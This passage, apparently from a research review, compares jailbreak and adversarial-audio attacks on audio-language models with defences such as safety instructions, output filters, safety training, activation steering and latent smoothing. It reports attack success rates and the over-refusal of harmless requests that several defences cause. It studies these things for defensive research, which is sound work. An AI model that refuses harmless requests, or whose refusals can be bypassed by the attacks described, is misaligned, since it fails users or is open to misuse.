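| Model | Direct question, no spoken remark | Description, after spoken remark | Leading question, no spoken remark | Leading question, after spoken remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22.0% | 38.8% | 71.1% | 79.7% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 21.4% | 47.9% | 86.0% | 95.7% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 15.6% | 58.2% | 89.0% | 99.2% |
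| Qwen2.5-Omni | 28.3% | 94.6% | 79.2% | 96.7% |
| GPT-4 Audio | 64.3% | 96.3% | 90.7% | 95.9% |
| R1-AQA | 80.1% | 10.5% | 77.6% | 93.2% |

Audio Flamingo 3 resisted most direct questions in text but accepted the spoken falsehood more than half the time (58.2% in the paper's results table, though its discussion gives 67.1%). Four of the other five models also did worse after the spoken remark. However, the first two columns are not directly comparable because the task changes from a yes-or-no question to an open description. That may be why R1-AQA did much better after the spoken remark.

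The leading questions better isolate the effect of the remark. The remark raised acceptance in all six models, by 5 to 18 points, but for sounds that would have been out of place in the scene, it lowered acceptance in two, Qwen2.5-Omni and GPT-4 Audio. A falsehood is therefore not always more effective in speech than in text, and a leading question in text already misleads most of these models most of the time.

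Seth and colleagues chose the six models for their strong results on benchmarks such as MMAU, so good clean scores evidently do not prevent this kind of error. The study does not report clean accuracy beside the attack results, so it can't show whether better scores reduce such errors. The rates also don't measure a drop in performance, because some models might have described a missing sound without any prompting. A fair baseline would require asking the models for the same description of the original recording.

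Model rankings also vary between such tests. *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models* (2025) inserted a voice that repeated a wrong answer to the question. Accuracy fell sharply for both models tested, though Qwen2.5-Omni held up slightly better than Audio Flamingo 3. But when Seth and colleagues asked both models for descriptions, Qwen2.5-Omni was much easier to mislead.

### Does robustness to noise predict robustness to attack?

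Luo and colleagues treat environmental robustness, which covers noise, echo and accents, as separate from adversarial robustness. Evidence from speech recognition supports this distinction. *Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) tests recognisers on 114 kinds of difficult audio, including two kinds of attack. A tailored attack is made for one recording, while a reusable attack applies the same alteration to many. The table shows how many points each condition added to the word error rate for five of the English models. The figures for ordinary conditions are adjusted for difficulty, so they can be compared down the column but not across the row.

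| Recogniser | Clean word error rate | Added by ordinary conditions | Added by tailored attacks | Added by reusable attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large | 8.0% | 13.0 | 53.6 | 6.2 |
| Parakeet RNN-T | 5.9% | 15.0 | 69.1 | 10.9 |
| Canary | 6.0% | 17.5 | 61.7 | 14.8 |
| Whisper base | 9.6% | 33.6 | 88.5 | 2.7 |
| Wav2Vec 2.0 large | 9.7% | 42.4 | 31.1 | 16.6 |

Of the five models, Wav2Vec 2.0 large performs worst under ordinary conditions but best against tailored attacks. Whisper base is the weakest against tailored attacks but the strongest against reusable ones, so even "robust to attack" is too broad a description unless it specifies the type of attack.

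Across the nine English models in the main results, damage from ordinary conditions and damage from tailored attacks have a correlation of −0.45, calculated from the published figures. Models that handle noise well tend, if anything, to do worse under attack. With so few models, the correlation is not statistically significant, and it changes to −0.89 without Whisper base. These nine are also the more accurate recognisers. When Shah and colleagues included the weaker ones, models with higher clean accuracy tended to be more robust to both noise and attacks, but the link was much weaker for attacks.

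The artificial task from 2018 suggests why noise is a poor guide to adversarial robustness. Random noise raises some of the 10,000 weak clues and lowers others, so the changes largely cancel. Noise with a typical size of 0.06 per clue moves their average by only about 0.0006. An attacker who shifts every clue by 0.06 in the same direction moves the average by 0.06, a hundred times as far. A model can therefore withstand loud noise and still fail under a much quieter alteration.

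Robustness to noise is therefore some guide to robustness against deliberate attacks within a family such as Whisper, where larger models improved on both, but not between models with different designs or training. In the deepfake test of audio-language models, for example, background noise succeeded almost equally often against Qwen2-Audio (54.2%) and Audio Flamingo 3 (56.4%), but deliberate rewording succeeded nearly three times as often against Audio Flamingo 3 as against Qwen2-Audio.

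## Do defences make a model safer by making it less able?

Some defences make a model safer partly by making it less able. Written safety instructions have made several audio-language models worse at answering harmless questions, and one of those models may have become safer mainly by answering fewer questions of any kind. Output filters and safety training have reduced harmful answers with little measured loss of ability. Over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests, is a more common side effect than lost ability, and general benchmarks often miss it.

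### One model, before and after

Testing the same model with and without a defence avoids the differences in developer, original training and release date that complicate comparisons between models. If attacks succeed half as often after a developer adds one instruction, and the drop is too large to be due to chance, the instruction caused it, but the test doesn't show how the instruction worked.

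Suppose a model understands 90% of harmful spoken requests and complies with 40% of those, giving an attack success rate of 36%. The table shows three hypothetical defences that each cut this rate to 12%.

| | No defence | Muffled audio | Blanket refusal | Selective refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests understood | 90% | 30% | 90% | 90% |
| Harmful answers, as a share of those understood | 40% | 40% | 13% | 13% |
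| Attack success rate | 36% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Harmless requests answered properly | 88% | 29% | 29% | 86% |

Muffling the audio leaves the model just as likely to comply with a harmful request that gets through clearly. Blanket refusal makes the model less likely to comply, but also makes it useless for most harmless requests. Only selective refusal improves safety with little loss of usefulness. Luo and colleagues use the term "alignment tax" for the loss of general usefulness that safety measures can cause.

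### Safety instructions and output filters

Peng and colleagues tested five defences on the 12 models in JALMBench. Three are written instructions developed for models that process images, with the word "image" changed to "audio". The strictest, AdaShield, instructs the model to examine the audio for signs of harm and to answer "I am sorry" if it finds any. The other two, LLaMA-Guard and Microsoft's Azure filter, check the model's finished answer and block it if it looks unsafe.

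The table gives averages over the 12 models. Attack success covers plain harmful requests and eight attacks. Clean accuracy is the share of the 455 spoken general-knowledge questions that a model answers correctly.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | 40.3% |
| JailbreakBench instruction | 43.7% | 38.1% |
| FigStep instruction | 40.5% | 38.0% |
| AdaShield instruction | 34.1% | 34.0% |
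| Azure output filter | 43.1% | 40.1% |
| LLaMA-Guard output filter | 35.7% | 40.2% |

LLaMA-Guard reduces attack success almost as much as AdaShield does, with almost no loss of accuracy. It filters the model's output and leaves the model unchanged, so it can't damage the model's understanding. It could still block useful answers, but general-knowledge questions are a poor test of that because their answers rarely resemble anything harmful.

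AdaShield's effects differ greatly between models, which its average doesn't show. The last two columns below, calculated from the published results, show how much each model's clean accuracy and attack success fell as a share of their original values.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Accuracy lost | Attack success lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiVA | 36.0% → 9.7% | 34.7% → 8.5% | 73% | 76% |
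| Qwen2-Audio | 44.2% → 25.3% | 49.3% → 28.6% | 43% | 42% |
| LLaMA-Omni | 27.3% → 20.4% | 70.3% → 51.8% | 25% | 26% |
| VITA-1.5 | 71.2% → 67.0% | 57.5% → 28.2% | 6% | 51% |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 88.6% → 84.0% | 35.2% → 19.7% | 5% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87.0% → 85.7% | 61.7% → 20.7% | 1% | 66% |

If a defence made a model fail on a random three-quarters of inputs, its correct answers and its harmful answers would both fall by about 75%. DiVA's results look much like this. Its accuracy under AdaShield is far below the 25% expected from guessing, so most of its replies probably contained no usable choice. For Qwen2-Audio and LLaMA-Omni, accuracy and attack success also fell in proportion to each other, but by less. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, attack success fell by two-thirds while accuracy barely changed, as selective refusal would produce.

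This comparison is rough because some of the attacks make dozens of attempts at each request, and random failures would do little to stop an attacker who keeps trying. The near-equal losses for DiVA therefore don't prove that its refusals were indiscriminate, but they make its lower attack success rate weak evidence that it is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

### Do stronger models pay less?

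The four models with clean accuracy above 50% lost between 1.3 and 4.6 points under AdaShield. For the five models between 25% and 50%, the change ranged from a gain of 2.0 points (Freeze-Omni) to a loss of 26.3 (DiVA). Stronger models therefore seem to lose less, but the evidence for this depends on how the loss is measured.

Across all 12 models, starting accuracy has almost no correlation with the number of points lost (about −0.05). Its correlation with the *share* of accuracy lost is about −0.68, which is statistically significant for 12 models. But that result depends heavily on SALMONN, SpeechGPT and Spirit LM, which started below 10% accuracy and lost most of it. Without them, the correlation weakens to about −0.32, which is far from significant for nine models.

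DiVA and Qwen2-Audio account for about 60% of the total accuracy loss, so the average loss of 6.3 points depends heavily on them. For five models, including DiVA and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the researchers put the instruction in the user's message because they could not add it to the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. This difference in placement can't explain the contrast between DiVA and Gemini, but it may affect other comparisons.

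AdaShield lowered attack success in all 12 models and accuracy in ten, which is enough to show the general direction of its effects. Twelve models are too few to show how the accuracy loss changes with capability, and the smallest losses could be chance, since Gemini's 1.3-point drop amounts to about six questions.

### The cost in refused requests

A model can keep its clean accuracy high while refusing far more requests that sound sensitive. Lin and colleagues tested for this by pairing spoken harmful questions with similar harmless ones, such as how to make a fake bank statement and how to obtain an official one. They also scored the models on AIR-Bench, a general audio benchmark with ratings from 1 to 10. The table shows the results for Qwen2-Audio.

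| Instruction | Refused harmful questions | Refused harmless twins | AIR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 21.6% | 7.43 |
| AdaShield | 75.6% | 36.0% | 7.39 |
| FigStep | 90.0% | 63.6% | 7.31 |

AdaShield raised refusals of harmful questions by 13.6 points and refusals of their harmless twins by 14.4. The model became more cautious, but no better at telling the two apart. Lin and colleagues summarise this with a balanced refusal rate:

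balanced refusal rate = (share of harmful questions refused + share of harmless questions not refused) / 2

The balanced refusal rate is 50% for a model that refuses everything, and also for one that refuses nothing. AdaShield lowered Qwen2-Audio's rate from 70.2% to 69.8%, and FigStep lowered it to 63.2%. With AdaShield, no attack based on the harmful questions succeeded against Kimi-Audio, but its balanced refusal rate fell from 61.4% to 52.6%. If the model refused every harmful question, it must also have refused about 95% of the harmless ones. Its AIR-Bench score fell only from 7.20 to 6.72.

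The measured loss of ability also depends on which clean test is used. AdaShield hardly changed Qwen2-Audio's AIR-Bench score, yet it cut the same model's accuracy from 44.2% to 25.3% in JALMBench. AIR-Bench rates the quality of an answer, while JALMBench's questions are multiple choice. A long safety instruction may impair the model's ability to answer in that format more than its understanding. The two teams may also have used different versions of AdaShield.

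Feng and colleagues measured over-refusal across ten open models in May 2026. They compared VoiceShield, a filter that screens the spoken request before it reaches the model, with a written instruction that told the models to answer harmless requests about sensitive topics.

| Defence | Average attack success rate | Success of changes in voice and language | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
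| None | 24.5% | 45.8% | 17.1% |
| VoiceShield | 16.5% | 44.1% | 30.7% |
| Written instruction | 6.4% | 9.8% | 46.1% |

The instruction gave much better protection, but the models then refused nearly half of the harmless requests. It still affected harmful requests more, reducing harmful answers by 74% and the share of harmless requests answered by 35%. VoiceShield cut the success rate of jailbreaks that state the harmful request openly from 17.6% to 0.4%, but did almost nothing against changes in voice and language. The 100 harmless requests come from a safety benchmark and often touch on sensitive subjects, so these refusal rates are probably higher than users would see in everyday conversation.

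The same instruction had very different costs in different models.

| Model | Average attack success rate | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| MiDashengLM | 32.0% → 10.7% | 5% → 14% |
| Fun-Audio-Chat | 17.7% → 4.3% | 14% → 26% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 26.0% → 1.0% | 6% → 53% |
| Voxtral Small | 54.0% → 17.2% | 1% → 51% |
| MOSS-Audio 4B | 5.3% → 4.3% | 56% → 75% |

MOSS-Audio 4B gained almost nothing from the instruction, and attacks that changed the voice and language succeeded more often with it (22%) than without it (12%). A model can therefore refuse more harmless requests without becoming safer.

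### Delay

A defence can also slow a model down, but a shorter delay may only mean that the model is answering less. Although VoiceShield took 0.136 seconds to screen a request, it cut the average total time for requests that all ten models rejected from 2.8 to 2.0 seconds, because blocked requests never reach the model. The written instruction cut that average to 2.4 seconds, mostly by making the refusals shorter.

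On requests that all ten models answered, the average time was 6.3 seconds with no defence, 6.6 with VoiceShield and 4.5 with the instruction. These averages cover different requests, so they don't show that the instruction makes models faster. Of the 200 requests, half of them harmless, the average with no defence covers 23 and the average with the instruction covers only 2.

Defences can also delay attackers. In JALMBench, LLaMA-Guard raised the average number of attempts needed for a successful attack by 118.6% for the three attacks that make repeated attempts, and AdaShield raised it by 63.8%. These figures cover only requests for which the defence eventually failed, so the delay is in addition to the protection measured by the success rates.

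### Training and internal changes

Safety training changes the model itself, so it could in principle damage many abilities at once. Pan and colleagues trained MiniCPM-o 2.6, one of the least safe omni-models in Omni-SafetyBench, on four existing safety datasets in turn. Two contained only text and two combined images with text. The table shows the model's conditional attack success rates, along with its accuracy on OmniBench, a general test for omni-models.

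| Training data | Text | Audio and text | Image, audio and text | OmniBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 15.6% | 49.8% | 61.3% | 44.8% |
| HH-Harmless (text) | 5.7% | 26.8% | 40.1% | 44.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (text) | 7.8% | 36.5% | 51.8% | 43.7% |
| VLGuard (images and text) | 5.6% | 16.9% | 25.2% | 43.7% |
| SPA-VL (images and text) | 5.7% | 16.9% | 20.1% | 42.6% |

VLGuard cut harmful answers to audio-and-text requests by about two-thirds and lowered the OmniBench score by 1.1 points. Because the harmful-answer rates exclude requests that the model didn't understand, a simple loss of understanding can't explain the improvement. This is some of the best evidence that a defence can make a model safer without making it much less able. But Pan and colleagues did not test harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so some of the improvement may have come from over-refusal.

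None of the four datasets contained audio, yet all of them made the model safer on audio. The gains were usually weaker than on the kind of input the model had trained on. Pan and colleagues measure this as the share of the possible improvement that training achieved:

gap recovered = (Safety-score after − Safety-score before) / (1 − Safety-score before)

Training on VLGuard raised the Safety-score for audio and text from 0.40 to 0.74, recovering 57% of the 0.60 gap. It recovered 69% for images and text, but only 51% when a request combined images, audio and text. The researchers then converted HH-Harmless and VLGuard into four input forms, including audio, and trained separate copies of the model on each. Training helped slightly more when its input form matched the test's, but it still recovered the least when a request combined all three media.

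Three methods that adjust the model's behaviour while it answers, without further training, lowered its OmniBench score by 0.6 to 1.8 points and protected it less. MiniCPM-o 2.6 still gave harmful answers to 36% to 45% of the audio-and-text requests it understood with these methods in place.

A more selective internal defence may be possible if models already detect harm that they fail to refuse. In *AEGIS*, Liao, Chiu and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal states of six models, including Gemma 4. The classifiers distinguished successful jailbreaks from harmless requests, most clearly in the middle and later layers, even though the models showed almost no tendency to refuse. But the jailbreaks may also have differed from the harmless requests in style, so the classifiers may not have been detecting harm alone.

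The defence uses a classifier in a middle layer to estimate risk. When the estimate is high enough, small components added to the later layers push the model towards refusal. Across the six models and three sets of attacks, the average rate of unsafe answers fell from 17.9% to 0.4%, or to 2.6% when the attack set used for testing was left out of training. Refusal of harmless requests rose by 6.3 points in the main test.

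Liao and colleagues tested the defence on Qwen2-Audio with and without the gate. Refusal of harmless requests rose by 5.3 points with the gate and by 21.9 points without it. Removing the gate changed protection little. The defence and the model were otherwise the same, so the extra refusals came from letting the added components act on every input.

Liao and colleagues also retested earlier defences on Qwen2-Audio and found far more over-refusal than the original papers suggest. Refusal of harmless requests rose by 41.6 points with SARSteer, which Lin and colleagues developed to limit over-refusal. It rose by 11.3 points with a training method called RRS, whereas *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection* (2025), which introduced RRS, reports an average increase of only 0.88 points across three models. Liao and colleagues used different harmless requests and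 retrained the rival methods on new data, and researchers may tune their own method more carefully than its competitors. Even so, an over-refusal figure from one test can't be assumed to hold on another. Liao and colleagues did not measure clean accuracy or try attacks designed to defeat their own defence.

### Smoothing a model that listens while it speaks

A full-duplex speech model listens and speaks at the same time, so an attacker can play sound to it at any moment. In September 2026, Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026), in *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing*, tested such a model against attacks that aimed to force a chosen response, silence the model or bypass its refusals. The attacks required full access to the model and kept changes to the sound at or below the estimated threshold of hearing.

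The defence, called smoothing, adds random noise during training, both to the audio and to the model's compressed representation of it. Training then penalises the model if the noise changes its response:

training loss = ordinary loss + 4 × KL(response to clean audio ‖ response to noisy audio)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of response probabilities. The finished model runs with no added noise or delay. The table compares smoothing with adversarial training, which directly trains the model on attacks. Voice quality is an automatic rating of how natural the model's speech sounds.

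| Defence | Forced response | Silenced | Refusal bypassed | Voice quality | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7% | 88.4% | 76.2% | 3.91 | 7.4% |
| Adversarial training | 19.4% | 17.2% | 15.8% | 3.70 | 8.9% |
| Smoothing | 8.3% | 11.2% | 9.1% | 3.82 | 7.7% |

Smoothing protects better than adversarial training and reduces performance on clean audio less, so a stronger defence does not always mean a larger loss. Within smoothing, though, more noise improved protection but lowered voice quality. When Shamsaie and Modarressi raised the noise setting from 0.0625 to 0.125 and then 0.25, forced responses fell from 21.5% to 14.2% and 8.3%, while voice quality fell from 3.90 to 3.88 and 3.82. This comparison is about as well controlled as any in the field, because it changes one setting in one model.

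Smoothing made both the forced-response and silencing attacks less effective, so it can't have worked by making the model unresponsive to audio. An unresponsive model would resist forced responses but would count as silenced. However, the study measures how well the model speaks and takes turns, not whether its answers are correct or how often it refuses harmless requests.

A second version of the defence comes with a mathematical guarantee. It runs the model on 1,000 noisy copies of the input and takes the most common type of response. If that response wins with probability at least *p*, no change to the internal representation smaller than *R* can alter it, where

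*R* = *σ* × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Here *σ* is the noise setting, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, and *R* is measured relative to the shape of the noise. Even if all 1,000 copies agree, the researchers can be confident only that *p* is at least 0.9931, so with *σ* = 0.25, *R* can be at most 0.25 × 2.46, or about 0.62. Alterations of that size have roughly 1/400 of the power of the strongest attacks in the study. The guarantee therefore covers none of the attacks they tested, and it requires about a thousand times as much computation.

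### What a defence report should give

A report on a defence should give attack success, clean accuracy, over-refusal and comprehension, both before and after the defence is applied. Each of the main studies leaves out at least one of these measurements.

| Study | Attack success | Clean accuracy | Over-refusal | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Lin and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
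| Pan and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Used in scoring, but rate not given |
| Feng and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Liao and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Shamsaie and Modarressi | Yes | Speech quality only | No | No |

The over-refusal test should include harmless requests that closely resemble the harmful ones, because Kimi-Audio's AIR-Bench score showed little about how much the model was refusing. Researchers should also test the same items before and after applying the defence, so that they can see which answers changed as well as how the averages changed.

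Comprehension probes should use the attack recordings with the defence switched on, and refusals should be counted separately. For DiVA, these tests could show whether AdaShield made the model refuse requests it still understood or stopped it from understanding the audio.
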